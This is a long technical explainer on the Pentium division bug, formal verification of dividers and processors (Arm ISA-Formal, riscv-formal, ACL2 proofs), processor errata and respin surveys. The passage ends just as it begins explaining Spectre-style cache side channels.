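In long division by hand, each step picks a digit, subtracts that multiple of the divisor and moves on by one place. The Pentium does the same in base 4, so each step produces two bits of the quotient, whereas its predecessor, the 486, produced one. The method is called SRT after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s. If *d* is the divisor, scaled to lie between 1 and 2, and pₖ is the remainder after *k* steps, the divider picks a digit qₖ and calculates:

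> pₖ₊₁ = 4(pₖ − qₖd)

The quotient is q₀ + q₁/4 + q₂/16 + …, and so on for as many digits as the format needs.

SRT uses the base 4 digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 instead of the usual 0 to 3, partly because a circuit can double a number by shifting it, while multiplying by 3 takes an extra addition. Allowing negative digits also means that more than one choice of digit is often correct. For example, 1.5 divided by 1.125 is 4/3. If the first digit is 1, the next remainder is 4 × (1.5 − 1.125) = 1.5 again, so all the digits can be 1, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … equals 4/3. If the first digit is 2, the next remainder is 4 × (1.5 − 2.25) = −3. The digit −2 then leads back to −3 every time, and 2 − 2/4 − 2/16 − … also equals 4/3.

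This freedom has a limit. If every remaining digit is 2, together they contribute 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3. No choice of digits can make up for a remainder larger than 8/3 of the divisor, so the divider has to keep every remainder between −8d/3 and 8d/3. For positive remainders, these digits do so:

| Remainder divided by divisor | Valid digits |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 or 1 |
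| 2/3 to 4/3 | 1 |
| 4/3 to 5/3 | 1 or 2 |
| 5/3 to 8/3 | 2 |

In each row, subtracting the chosen multiple leaves a remainder between −2d/3 and 2d/3, and multiplying by 4 gives a value between −8d/3 and 8d/3. The 8d/3 bound is therefore an inductive invariant of the division.

*How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (Gwennap, December 1994) calls the division algorithm "somewhat self-correcting". *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) describes this as a popular misconception. When two digits are valid, later digits adjust for whichever one the divider picks, but after an invalid digit the divider can never get back to the right quotient.

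### The lookup table and the carry-save remainder

Because the valid ranges overlap, the divider can choose a digit from rough values of the remainder and the divisor. The Pentium looks up the digit in a table of 2,048 cells, with 16 columns for the divisor, in steps of 1/16, and 128 rows for the remainder, from −8 to 8 in steps of 1/8. Many cells lie outside the 8/3 bound, where no remainder should fall, and Intel filled these with 0.

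Calculating the exact remainder at every step would take too long, because a carry may have to travel through the whole number. The Pentium therefore stores the remainder in carry-save form, which keeps the digit sums and the carries not yet added as two separate numbers. In decimal, 58 + 67 gives the digit sums 15 and the carries 110, which add up to 125.

To find the row, the divider rounds each of the two numbers that make up the remainder down to a multiple of 1/8, then adds the results. If each number is 1.12, the remainder is 2.24, which belongs in the row that starts at 2.125. But each number rounds down to 1.0, so the divider uses the row that starts at 2.0, which is one row too low.

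Each digit in the table therefore has to be valid for remainders in its own row and for those that belong one row higher. For example, the digit 1 is valid for remainders up to 5/3 of the divisor, but its region in the table has to end 1/8 lower because the divider may read a row when the remainder is slightly too large for it. The upper edge of the region for 2 is an exception. It must not move down, because the divider may read the correct row for a remainder just below the 8/3 bound, and that row has to contain a 2.

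### Five harmful cells

One of the faulty columns covers divisors from 17/16 up to, but not including, 18/16. The largest remainder in this column is just below 8/3 × 18/16 = 3, so the row from 2.875 to 3 should contain a 2, but in the faulty Pentium it contained a 0. The columns that start at 20/16, 23/16, 26/16 and 29/16 had a similar error.

*Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 1995) works out the effect for a divisor of exactly 18/16 and a remainder of exactly 3. This case is at the corner of the bad cell, just outside it, but cases inside the cell can come arbitrarily close to it.

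1. With the correct digit, 2, the divider would subtract 9/4 from 3 and multiply the remaining 3/4 by 4, which gives 3.
2. With the digit 0, it subtracts nothing and multiplies 3 by 4, which gives 12.
3. The register can hold only numbers from −8 to just under 8. It wraps around every 16, so the bits for 12 mean −4.
4. The lowest valid remainder for this divisor is −3, so −4 falls in the unused part of the table. The divider finds another 0 there and multiplies by 4 again. The result, −16, wraps around to 0.

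The whole remainder of 3 is lost. The divider then continues normally and returns the quotient for a dividend that is too small by 3 times a power of 2. The power depends on the step at which the error happened. In the other four columns, Pratt finds that the dividend is too small by 4 times a power of 2, which is itself a power of 2.

Tim Coe, an engineer at Vitesse Semiconductor, worked out the Pentium's algorithm from its wrong answers and found the best-known example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. The correct result begins 1.33382, but a Pentium gave 1.333739068902, according to *Undocumented Corner*, a column in the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's*. Multiplying that by the divisor gives 4,195,579, which is too small by 256, or 2⁸. This agrees with Pratt's analysis. The divisor is one less than 3 × 2²⁰, so after scaling it is just below 24/16, at the end of the column that starts at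 23/16.

### Why the error was so rare

Gwennap reports Intel's estimate that the bug affected 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ of operand pairs, or about one in nine billion. Pratt calculates the same rate for double precision and one in 40 billion for single precision.

Five bad cells out of 2,048 would cause far more errors if divisions reached all cells equally often. Edelman proves that the remainder can enter a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and that it reaches that cell only if the bits the divider ignores are close to their highest possible values. The fifth to tenth bits after the divisor's binary point must also all be 1, so only about one divisor in 200 is at risk. Pratt finds that even then the error cannot happen before the ninth step.

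Shirriff adds that Intel's table happened to favour the larger digit wherever two were valid, which subtracts more and keeps the remainder away from the upper edge. Divisions could reach the missing cells only because the remainder was kept in carry-save form. In that form the remainder can be read one row too low, which can select the smaller digit, and several such readings can bring the remainder to a missing cell.

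How often users would see an error depended on the numbers they divided. Intel assumed 1,000 random divisions a day and estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would see one error in 27,000 years. IBM assumed 4.2 million divisions a day and one error per 100 million divisions, or one every 24 days. Gwennap considers IBM's number of divisions absurd, because recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions.

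IBM's argument about the operands had some merit, though. Divisors like 3 are harmless, but 2.999999 can trigger the bug because its binary form has a long row of 1s. Pratt took whole numbers below 100, subtracted one millionth from each and divided them by one another. About one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. Shirriff calls such operands contrived and knows of nobody except Nicely who noticed the bug in actual use.

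### A script error or a mathematical mistake

Intel explained the bug in a white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994). According to the passage that Shirriff quotes, engineers generated the table numerically and wrote a script to load it into a programmable logic array (PLA), a grid of transistors that computes the table's contents. An error in the script left out "a few lookup entries". Tom Halfhill reported at the time in the magazine *BYTE* that nobody had compared the PLA with the original table (reprinted in Schestowitz, 2024, *x86 Lowered the Standards of Hardware Products*).

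Shirriff examined the PLA under a microscope, worked out the logic formula for each row of transistors and reconstructed the table. The table lacked 16 entries, not five, but divisions can reach only five of the missing cells, so the other 11 do no harm. The pattern matches the mistake of moving the upper edge of the region for 2 down by 1/8, as if that edge needed the same carry-save correction as other borders. Each row of the table is 1/8 high, so this shift removes exactly one cell from each of the 16 columns.

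Pratt suspected this mistake in 1995 from the five harmful entries alone. Shirriff's evidence is much stronger, because a copying error would be unlikely to remove one cell from the same edge of every column. It shows what the table contained but not how the mistake came about. Shirriff suspects that Intel's statement is technically true but misleading, and that the "script" was a program that calculated the table with the wrong bound.

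The correction is also visible in the silicon. Gwennap and other writers at the time reported that Intel had added the missing terms to the PLA. Shirriff found that Intel had instead filled all the unused cells with 2. This removed the upper edge, so it could no longer be put in the wrong place. The simpler table needed 74 rows of transistors, down from 112. Intel could have used this table from the start, since the contents of a truly unreachable cell don't affect the result.

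### Whether the divider had a proof

Some accounts of the bug involve a faulty proof. Robert Colwell, the architect of Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro, wrote in *The Pentium Chronicles* that managers had asked for a smaller circuit shortly before release. By his account, the engineers shrank a table reused from the 486 and had a proof that the change was safe, but the proof was wrong and the testers relied on it.

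Shirriff points out that the 486 used a different division method and had no such table. The faulty PLA also had eight empty rows, which an engineer trying to save space could have removed. Colwell worked in Oregon and the Pentium team was in California, so he may have heard the story second-hand.

Even if Colwell was right about the proof, it was apparently an argument by engineers and not a formal check by a computer. Pratt also warns that proofs by hand are unreliable, and that people who have one may see little reason to pay for a machine-checked proof as well. Pratt even says that manual verification has "negative value", which is too harsh as a general rule because a proof by hand can find errors and often serves as the plan for a machine-checked one.

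None of these accounts describes a machine-checked proof of the Pentium's divider before its release. Bryant wrote in 1996 that verification researchers had paid little attention to arithmetic circuits, partly because designers trusted conventional simulation to find the errors in them. Intel seems not to have applied formal verification to the divider, so the bug is not an example of an error that formal verification missed.

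### Which checks could have found the bug

An equivalence check between the PLA and the table would have caught the mistake if a script dropped entries from a correct table, but not if the table was already wrong, because the PLA would have matched it. Similarly, a layout-versus-schematic check could have found missing transistors only if the schematic still contained them.

The Pentium had a circuit for testing this table. It stepped through the table's inputs in a pseudo-random order and combined the outputs into a 13-bit checksum. Shirriff notes that the test could detect a manufacturing defect but not the bug, because the chip contained the values that Intel intended.

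Random simulation would probably have missed the error as well. At the testing speed implied by Pouarz and Agrawal's estimate, simulating nine billion operand pairs would take about ten months. According to Pratt, a Pentium does that many divisions in 75 minutes, so a long random test on early silicon could have found the bug if it compared the results with a reliable reference. Intel later ran more than a trillion test cases, enough to expect over 100 errors.

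Better-chosen operands can save much of this time. Edelman recommends a test program by William Kahan, a computer scientist who specialised in floating-point arithmetic. The program concentrates on cases near the borders between digits.

Engineers can also try to exercise every table entry that a division can reach. Pratt argues that this approach has a basic weakness. Engineers who wrongly believe an entry is unreachable will not test it, and a coverage report based on the same belief will not show the gap. Random tests don't depend on this belief, but they rarely reach such an entry.

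A proof of the remainder bound would have caught the bug under either explanation. Bryant's version of the property, with *p* as the remainder before a step and *p′* as the one after it, is:

> If −8d ≤ 3p ≤ 8d, then −8d ≤ 3p′ ≤ 8d and p′ = 4(p − qd).

The proof has to hold for every remainder within the bound, including those that no division produces, so it would have failed at the 11 harmless gaps as well as the five harmful ones. An engineer might have dismissed the harmless ones as false alarms, but filling all 16 gaps would have been easier than showing that any of them was unreachable.

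### Proving a single step

Bryant tested this idea with binary decision diagrams (BDDs). BDDs grow exponentially for a complete divider, so Bryant checked only one step. Intel had not published its circuit, so Bryant built a substitute from Coe's software model, with about 1,100 gates operating on 70-bit numbers. A second circuit, of about 4,300 gates, checked whether the first circuit's inputs and outputs satisfied the property.

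The proof succeeded with a correct table and failed when Bryant changed the five harmful entries from 2 to 0. Each run took about ten minutes and 112 megabytes of memory on a workstation of the time. Bryant also removed the table from the circuit and had the program calculate which digits each cell could contain. The calculation took about 12 minutes and showed that the five entries had to be 2.

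One step is enough for the digits of the quotient because the steps are all alike. Edelman shows by induction that, after *k* steps, the exact quotient is:

> p₀/d = q₀ + q₁/4 + … + qₖ₋₁/4ᵏ⁻¹ + (pₖ/d)/4ᵏ

The last term is the remaining error. If the bound holds at every step, this term is at most (8/3)/4ᵏ. After the Pentium's 34 steps, that is 1/(3 × 2⁶⁵), small enough for the chip's most precise number format. The argument also requires the first remainder to be within the bound. Bryant's check did not cover exponents or rounding.

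In *Verifying SRT Dividers with BDDs*, a message to an internet newsgroup, Bryant (1995) estimates that one person-month of work, costing less than $20,000, would have saved Intel the $475 million. Bryant admits that this is easy to say in hindsight. Intel would have had to choose the divider over many other circuits that might have contained an error. The BDD method also could not verify the checking circuit, so a mistake there could have hidden one in the divider.

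### Proofs of complete dividers

Other researchers used theorem provers, programs that check a mathematical argument step by step and can automate parts of it. Theorem provers can handle numbers of any length, so they avoid the growth of BDDs, but a person usually has to plan the proof.

Clarke, German and Zhao used the theorem prover Analytica on an SRT design that George Taylor had published in the 1980s. They described the lookup table in abstract form and proved that it defines every digit the divider needs, the property the Pentium's table lacked. In *Modular Verification of SRT Division* (1996), Ruess, Shankar and Srivas went further by proving the general theory of SRT division in the PVS system and then applying it to a particular circuit, including its data path and table. They describe the proofs for both the theory and the circuit as highly automated.

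Another method from 1996, word-level model checking, treats groups of bits as whole numbers. It handled both the arithmetic and the control logic of SRT circuits for division and square roots, with more than 600 state variables in total.

AMD, Intel's main competitor in PC processors, also turned to machine-checked proofs. In a March 1996 report, Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann described their proof of the division algorithm in the AMD5K86 processor, which they had checked with the theorem prover ACL2. The algorithm ran as microcode, so the proof covered a small program rather than a hardwired divider.

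Russinoff's *A Mechanically Verified Commercial SRT Divider* describes a later ACL2 proof for the RTL of the integer divider in AMD's "Llano" processor. The proof starts from the SRT algorithm and works down through increasingly detailed models to the RTL. An error in the RTL's copy of the table would therefore make the proof fail, even if the algorithm on paper were correct.

Russinoff writes that earlier published work, by contrast, covered only the high-level algorithm. That seems a little unfair, as Bryant had worked at the gate level, though only on one step. In *A Light-Weight Framework for Hardware Verification*, Kern, Ono-Tesfaye and Greenstreet even proved that a transistor-level model of an SRT divider, including timing, implements the specification. However, Russinoff's divider was a commercial product, and AMD built the chip from its RTL.

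Engineers can also check or create the table with a program that has been proved correct. Russinoff's *Computation and Formal Verification of SRT Quotient and Square Root Digit Selection* presents programs that test a proposed table, find the smallest possible table for a given base and generate it. Because ACL2 has checked these programs, they avoid the weakness of Bryant's unverified checking circuit. They apply to designs that use the largest possible set of digits, which in base 4 is −3 to 3, so they would not have worked on the Pentium's table without changes.

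Proofs can also show that a smaller table is safe. Engineers at Oracle (2016) calculated how errors in a lookup table affect the final result of a division. They first wrote the calculation in Java and later verified it in ACL2. By repeating it with smaller tables, they found they could shrink the division table by 50 percent and the square root table by 75 percent. Colwell believed this kind of change had caused the Pentium bug, but in Oracle's case a computer had checked the argument.

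### Replacing tests with proofs at Intel

Intel first used formal verification alongside testing, then used it to replace some tests. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola et al., 2009) describes the largest published example. The execution engine carries out the processor's basic operations, including its arithmetic. Formal verification became the main way to check this part of the Core i7, and the team stopped writing tests to meet coverage targets for it.

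The main method was symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit with variables as inputs instead of 0s and 1s. One run can cover every operand, and the tool compares the resulting formulas with a specification. The work took about 20 person-years, compared with one person-month for Bryant's, but it covered the data paths, control logic and internal state of the whole execution engine, while Bryant's covered one step of a divider.

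Work published since then only partly shows current practice. Commercial tools can verify adders and multipliers, as Pouarz and Agrawal's work at Arm shows, but dividers are still harder, and the algebraic methods that work well for multipliers are difficult to apply to them. Companies also rarely publish which units of a new processor they have proved correct, so a buyer usually can't tell whether its divider has been fully proved correct or only tested.

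## How complete a specification is and which bugs reach silicon

A design can pass every property in a formal run and still contain a bug that none of the properties cover. For example, Bryant's bound on the remainder exposes the Pentium's missing table entries, but a divider that satisfies the bound can still round the last digit wrongly. Engineers therefore have to ask whether their properties are sufficient and whether each proof is correct.

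### Properties that fix every output

In the strict sense, a set of properties is complete if any two designs that satisfy all of them give the same outputs whenever they receive the same inputs. Division of whole numbers makes a convenient example. If *n* is the number to divide, *d* the divisor, *q* the quotient and *r* the remainder, two properties are enough:

> n = qd + r
>
> 0 ≤ r < d

With only the equation, a circuit that divides 7 by 2 could return 3 remainder 1, but also 2 remainder 3 or even 0 remainder 7. The limit on *r* leaves only the right answer. To see that this always works, suppose that two dividers satisfy both properties and return *q*, *r* and *q′*, *r′*. Subtracting one equation from the other gives:

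> (q − q′)d = r′ − r

Both remainders lie between 0 and *d* − 1, so they differ by less than *d*. Their difference is also a multiple of *d*, so it must be 0, and the two dividers agree. A solver can check for disagreements without a design by assuming the properties hold for two sets of outputs and searching for an input on which the outputs differ.

Engineers have to exempt division by zero because no remainder satisfies 0 ≤ *r* < 0, and the exemption leaves both the quotient and the remainder unspecified. Architects have filled this gap differently. RISC-V, an open ISA, requires a quotient whose bits are all 1, while a 64-bit Arm processor returns 0 and an Intel processor raises an exception. A set of properties that requires RISC-V's result is complete, but it is wrong for an Arm chip.

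Like an ISA, the two equations do not specify when the result arrives. Properties that fixed the exact clock tick would rule out a faster divider, so engineers usually require the right values only when a signal such as *done* is 1.

### Coverage measured on the design

A complete set of properties is effectively a second description of the design, and writing one takes a lot of work. Many teams instead rely on weaker measures of completeness, which show how much of the existing design the properties depend on.

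Suppose an engineer proves only one property of an adder, that the sum of two even numbers is even. The tool can then report the proof core, the part of the circuit that the proof used. Here that is the XOR gate that computes the lowest bit. The proof would succeed whatever the rest of the adder did, so the engineer learns that the upper bits need more properties.

The XOR gate counts as covered, although the property barely constrains it. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the property only requires the gate to output 0 when both of its inputs are 0. An AND or OR gate does that too. Mutation coverage can expose this gap, because the property still passes when the tool replaces the XOR gate with an OR gate. This method takes longer, since the tool has to repeat the check for each change.

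Both measures start from the design, so neither can reveal what is missing from it. If the engineer forgot the adder's overflow flag, there is no gate to include in a proof core or to mutate. An assertion that copies a design mistake can also score well. If the RTL computes the carry as *ab*, which ignores the incoming carry, and an assertion demands *ab*, the carry logic is in the core and the assertion catches every mutation that changes the logic's function. The coverage report then shows no gap in the carry logic, although the adder is wrong.

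### Checking Arm processors against the architecture

Processor designers have an independent reference, because the ISA describes every instruction without reference to a particular circuit. In *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal*, Reid, Chen and colleagues (2016) explain how Arm uses this reference in a method called ISA-Formal:

1. Start the processor with no instructions in progress.
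2. Let the tool feed it any instructions for a number of clock ticks, so that it can get into a complicated state.
3. Choose one type of instruction, such as addition, and read the registers just before and just after it finishes.
4. Compare the change with the one that the ISA prescribes.

ISA-Formal is good at finding errors in forwarding. A modern processor works on several instructions at once, and forwarding passes a result to a later instruction before that result reaches the register file. ISA-Formal reads the operands from the completed register state, so a wrongly forwarded operand shows up as a wrong result.

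In one pre-release Arm processor, which could start two instructions at once, an instruction could take its input from the wrong place if it followed a conditional instruction whose condition was false. The shortest program that triggered the error had five instructions, the first of which had to start in a particular one of the two pipelines. Finding the error in simulation would have required tests written for that processor's forwarding paths. Reid and colleagues checked about a dozen handwritten properties with a formal verification tool, which found the sequence after two minutes.

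Handwritten properties can leave gaps. The paper's example for addition checks that the destination register receives the right sum, but not that the other registers stay unchanged. If the addition also corrupted another register, the check of the next instruction would start from the corrupted value and might pass.

The full method uses the complete specification of each instruction instead. Arm's architecture for phones and other large systems, v8-A, shares a manual with its real-time version, and that manual has more than 2,500 pages and 1,280 instruction encodings. Arm's engineers therefore wrote a program that translates the manual's instruction definitions into Verilog. Making the manuals precise enough for a computer to execute took five years, according to *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016). Engineers still have to write code for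 each processor to extract the register values from the hardware. This code took between 1,000 and 4,600 lines on the five processors on which they used the full method.

Reid and colleagues tried ISA-Formal on eight processors and found bugs in all of them. Floating-point and vector instructions accounted for 25 percent of the bugs, and memory instructions and branches for 21 percent each. The method does not check the floating-point unit or the memory system itself, so these bugs were in the logic that connects the units to the rest of the processor. For floating-point results, the check can be limited to inputs such as 0, 1 and infinity, which are enough to reveal a swapped operand but not most arithmetic errors.

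Arm's checks in 2016 were also bounded, meaning that they covered only runs up to a limited length. To verify the instruction set completely, Arm would have needed proofs for runs of any length and proofs that the processor never loses, duplicates or reorders an instruction. It had the second kind of proof for only some processors. Exceptions, instruction fetching and memory management needed further work. The engineers also used temporary assumptions to exclude known bugs so that the tool would search for new ones, and they removed each assumption once the designers had fixed the bug.

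Arm later used the method on processors from all three of its main product lines, including the Cortex-A53, Cortex-R52 and Cortex-M33, according to slides by Reid (2017). Slides by Ploix (2026), from the open-source chip organisation lowRISC, describe extending ISA-Formal to "fully convergent" proofs, which hold for any number of ticks. The design being checked is a version of the open-source processor CVA6 with CHERI, a set of extensions that restrict which memory each part of a program may use.

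### RISC-V and its two formal references

Many designers make RISC-V processors, so a shared way to check them is especially useful. The open-source framework riscv-formal defines an interface through which a processor reports each completed instruction, including the registers it read and wrote and the address of the next instruction. One group of checks compares each report with a Verilog description of the instruction. Others check that a register still contains the value last written to it, and that each instruction's address matches the next address reported by the previous instruction. Together, these checks can catch an add instruction that corrupts a register other than its destination.

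Multiplication is too hard for most of these proofs, so the framework can replace it with a simpler operation in both the processor and the reference. One substitute adds the two operands and XORs the sum with a fixed number. The checks then test whether the right operands reach the multiplier and the result reaches the right register, but the multiplier itself needs a separate proof. Most users also run the checks only up to a fixed number of clock cycles, so a pass usually doesn't cover bugs that take longer to appear.

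RISC-V International, which maintains the architecture, has adopted a model written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets, as its official formal specification. The model covers enough of the architecture to boot Linux. Software can turn it into an emulator for comparison with simulations, or into definitions for theorem provers. The instruction descriptions in riscv-formal are separate from this model, so passing the riscv-formal checks does not prove that a design meets the official specification.

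An official RISC-V model can't determine every correct result on its own, because the specification deliberately leaves some choices to designers. For example, a processor may handle a load from a misaligned address itself or raise an exception and leave the work to software. Engineers have to configure the model to match their processor, and a wrong setting can cause a false alarm or make a wrong result look right.

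Comparing processors with one another is a poor substitute for comparing them with a reference, because they can share a bug. *ReFuzz* (2025), which tests processors with programs derived from earlier tests, found the same counting error in the open-source core Rocket and two versions of another core, BOOM. RISC-V has a register that counts completed instructions. The instructions ECALL and EBREAK, which deliberately raise exceptions, should not increase the count, but they did on all three cores. The cores share the module that contains this register, so they all produced the same wrong count. Checking only an instruction's result register would also miss this error.

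### Errors in the specification itself

The specification can also be wrong. Reid reports that correcting errors in Arm's v8-A manual changed 12 percent of the lines in the company's processor specification. Arm's engineers found many such errors by running the specification on tests meant for processors. This method finds an error only if the tests contain the right answer and exercise the faulty passage.

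Software developers also depend on these texts. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, needed a bug fix because the architecture specification did not describe everything an instruction did. The Xen hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one computer, had a more dangerous problem with SYSRET, an instruction that operating systems use to return control to an ordinary program. If the return address is invalid, AMD processors leave privileged mode before reporting the fault, while Intel processors report it before leaving. Xen's code was safe on AMD processors, but on Intel processors an attacker could exploit this to take control of the system. Each company's specification covered only its own processors.

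In *Who guards the guards?*, Reid (2017) looked for errors in the specification of v8-M, Arm's architecture for microcontrollers, by writing a second, much shorter specification and checking the first against it. Executable specifications describe what each instruction does, but they are less suited to expressing what must never happen. Arm's architects often think in such general rules, for example that one event cannot occur unless software has enabled it. Reid collected rules for the second specification from the manual's English text, recent bugs and conversations with the architects.

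The result was 38 invariants and 23 other properties. As Reid describes in *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification* (2017), a program turned the 15,000-line specification into about half a million lines of logic for a solver. The solver then had to prove the invariants by induction, starting from a reset, and show that the properties hold after every step. Every invariant passed the reset check, but the results for a step were mixed:

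| TrustZone security features | Invariants proved | Invariants timed out | Properties proved | Properties failed | Properties timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 36 of 38 | 2 | 21 of 23 | 1 | 1 |
| On | 33 of 38 | 5 | 19 of 23 | 2 | 2 |

The time-outs matter because every proof about a step may assume all the invariants. If one of the unproved invariants is false, proofs that depend on it do not apply to the real architecture. Reid therefore presented the method as a way to find bugs and did not claim a full guarantee. A failed property could also mean that Reid had written the property incorrectly.

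The work found 12 errors in a specification that Arm had already tested extensively. Two affected security, and Arm fixed all 12. The short specification could contain errors too, but people can review its 61 statements much more carefully than the 15,000 lines of Arm's specification. Stating the rules in a different form also reduces the chance that both specifications contain the same mistake.

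### Errata in finished processors

Processor makers publish lists of bugs found after release, called errata. Intel's official description, reproduced in *Hardware Bugs and Fuzzing* (Yan, 2024), defines errata as design defects or errors that may make a processor deviate from its published specifications. A processor cannot deviate from a requirement that the specification doesn't include, so errata lists provide little evidence about missing requirements.

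The lists have long been substantial. Sarangi, Narayanasamy and colleagues (2007) wrote that almost every modern processor had tens or even hundreds of design errors discovered after shipment. The largest systematic collection is *RemembERR*, a 2022 study of errata for Intel's Core processors and AMD's processors from 2008 onwards. It started with 2,563 entries, but many described the same bug in a different processor. The researchers merged duplicates by comparing titles and reading the entries:

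| Company | Entries | Distinct errata |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 2,057 | 743 |
| AMD | 506 | 385 |
| Total | 2,563 | 1,128 |

Some of the bugs persisted through 11 generations. The difference between the companies also depends on how many products each sold, how hard people looked for bugs and what each company chose to publish, so it is not a measure of quality.

Two researchers then independently classified every erratum by what triggers the bug, the circumstances in which it appears, and its visible effects. They initially agreed on more than 80 percent of the classifications and resolved the rest in seven rounds of discussion. Forty-nine percent of the errata need at least two types of trigger. The most common triggers are writes to configuration registers, changes of power state, and power throttling, which slows the processor to limit its power use. More than two-thirds of the errata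 occur inside virtual machines or require System Management Mode, a mode for firmware.

*ISAAC* (2025), a paper on faster processor testing, describes a bug that appears only under narrow conditions. On AMD's Zen 3 processors, a store that crosses a boundary between two 4-kilobyte blocks of memory may fail to raise a debugging exception, but only with rare internal timing. A formal tool can in principle find such combinations without anyone guessing them. To do so, it needs a model that contains all the relevant parts and a property about debugging exceptions.

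Many of the common triggers involve power management and privileged modes, which span several blocks of the chip and often involve firmware. A proof about one block easily leaves out these interactions. However, the errata do not prove that formal checks fail in these areas, because errata lists exclude bugs fixed before release, and companies may have fixed most arithmetic bugs by then.

Customers often have to live with the errors. *RemembERR* found no suggested workaround for 35.9 percent of Intel's errata and 28.1 percent of AMD's.

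### The fall in first-silicon success

Errata describe bugs in chips that companies decided to sell. Bugs found earlier, in the first manufactured samples, may require a respin. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design and verification software, has surveyed engineers about respins since 2007 with the Wilson Research Group. The company uses "first-silicon success" to mean that a chip goes into production without a respin.

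*The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens EDA, 2026) reports a steep drop. Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* gives the figures up to 2020, and SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* gives the one for 2022:

| Survey | First-silicon success |
|---|---|
| 2010 to 2020 | 30 to 33%, except 26% in 2018 |
| 2022 | 24% |
| 2024 | 14.4% |
| 2026 | 5% |

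Siemens EDA reports that 320 of the 604 participants in 2026 worked on custom chips (IC/ASIC projects) and 284 on FPGA projects. The 5 percent is a share of the custom-chip group, or about 16 people. In a random sample of this size, chance would usually shift the figure by only two or three percentage points, and changes in who answered are a bigger concern.

Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) says that participants used to come from industry lists, including members of the company's own Verification Academy, but that since 2024 a sample provider has recruited people who meet certain criteria. It warns against direct comparisons across this change. However, Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes the 2024 sample as a random selection from industry lists. If the newer account is right, the method changed before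 the 2024 survey, and the 2024 and 2026 figures are comparable. If the older account is right, the method changed between those two surveys, as the figure fell from 14.4 to 5 percent.

The survey also relies on participants' reports about their own projects. Processors and AI accelerators, which are particularly complex, were strongly represented in 2026. Siemens EDA also has a commercial interest in the result. *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, for example, uses the decline to introduce the company's tools. That does not make the numbers wrong, and the company left its sales team's customer list out of the 2024 sample to reduce bias.

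### What causes the respins

Logic and functional errors remain a major cause of respins in the 2026 survey. Participants also reported problems with firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. In 2022, the five leading causes were logic errors, analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield, in that order. Equivalence checking and property verification can help with logic errors and some clocking problems, but they do not detect excessive power consumption or low yield.

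Even a logic error may begin in the specification. Foster, who leads the survey at Siemens EDA, wrote about the 2022 results that design errors were the main root cause of functional flaws, but that changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications were a common theme. If customers change their requirements after tape-out, a proof that the design meets the old ones won't prevent a respin.

Some respins are also planned. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys says some large chipmakers allow for as many as four. A company that needs a new AI chip quickly may prefer to test early silicon and correct it later. Such a project counts as unsuccessful in the survey even though it went as intended.

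The decline could mean that teams check their chips less well. Matt Graham of Cadence, another maker of design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without a matching increase in staff. Foster also points to carmakers and cloud companies that have begun to design their own chips, and argues in Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that many of them underestimate verification. Both explanations come from people whose companies sell verification tools, but they are plausible.

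Teams may also have more to check. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) argues that a product can fail when hardware and software interact, even if every block is correct and every formal property passes. The errata suggest something similar, since so many involve power management and configuration by software. However, the range of reported causes may have broadened partly because the questionnaire changed. Siemens EDA only began tracking safety and security flaws in 2020, when 11 and 10 percent of projects, respectively, reported them as contributing to respins.

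FPGA teams do not have to make new masks or deal with the yield of a new chip, yet 87 percent of FPGA projects in the 2024 survey had at least one serious bug that reached production, and the 2026 survey reports a further rise. Physical problems in manufacturing therefore cannot explain the whole trend. But weaker checking can contribute to the FPGA results as well as more complicated systems, and FPGA teams often skip equivalence checks.

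Siemens EDA says its survey does not establish a cause, and the evidence fits a combination of weak checking and incomplete specifications. To separate the two, companies would have to publish more about the bugs behind their respins, including whether each bug violated a written requirement, which points to weak checking, or occurred in behaviour that no requirement covered.

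## Spectre-class side channels

A flaw in behaviour that no requirement covers can affect almost every fast processor at once. In January 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that let a program read data it has no right to see. Spectre worked on Intel and AMD processors and on Arm-based phone chips. The processors returned the right result for every instruction, but an attacker could infer the secret data from how long later operations took.

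### Speculation, rollback and the cache

A read from main memory can take several hundred clock ticks. When a program's next step depends on the value being read, a fast processor guesses the step instead of waiting. A branch predictor supplies the likely outcome, based on records of earlier decisions. The processor saves a checkpoint of its registers and continues along the guessed path, which is called speculative execution. If the guess was right, the processor keeps the results and has lost no time. If it was wrong, the processor restores the checkpoint and takes the other path.

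Processors also execute instructions out of order, starting any instruction whose inputs are ready even if earlier ones are still waiting. They finalize the results in program order. If an earlier instruction raises an exception, the processor discards any work already done on later ones. Researchers call these discarded instructions transient.

This rollback restores the registers and keeps discarded results out of memory, but it does not restore the cache. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data in blocks called lines, typically 64 or 128 bytes long. A value is the same whether it comes from the cache or from main memory, so a leftover line speeds up a later read but can't make a later result wrong.

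An attacker can measure that difference with a method called Flush+Reload. The attacker removes a line of shared memory from the cache, lets the victim program run, and then times a read from the same line. If the read is fast, the victim has used that line.

### How Spectre and Meltdown work

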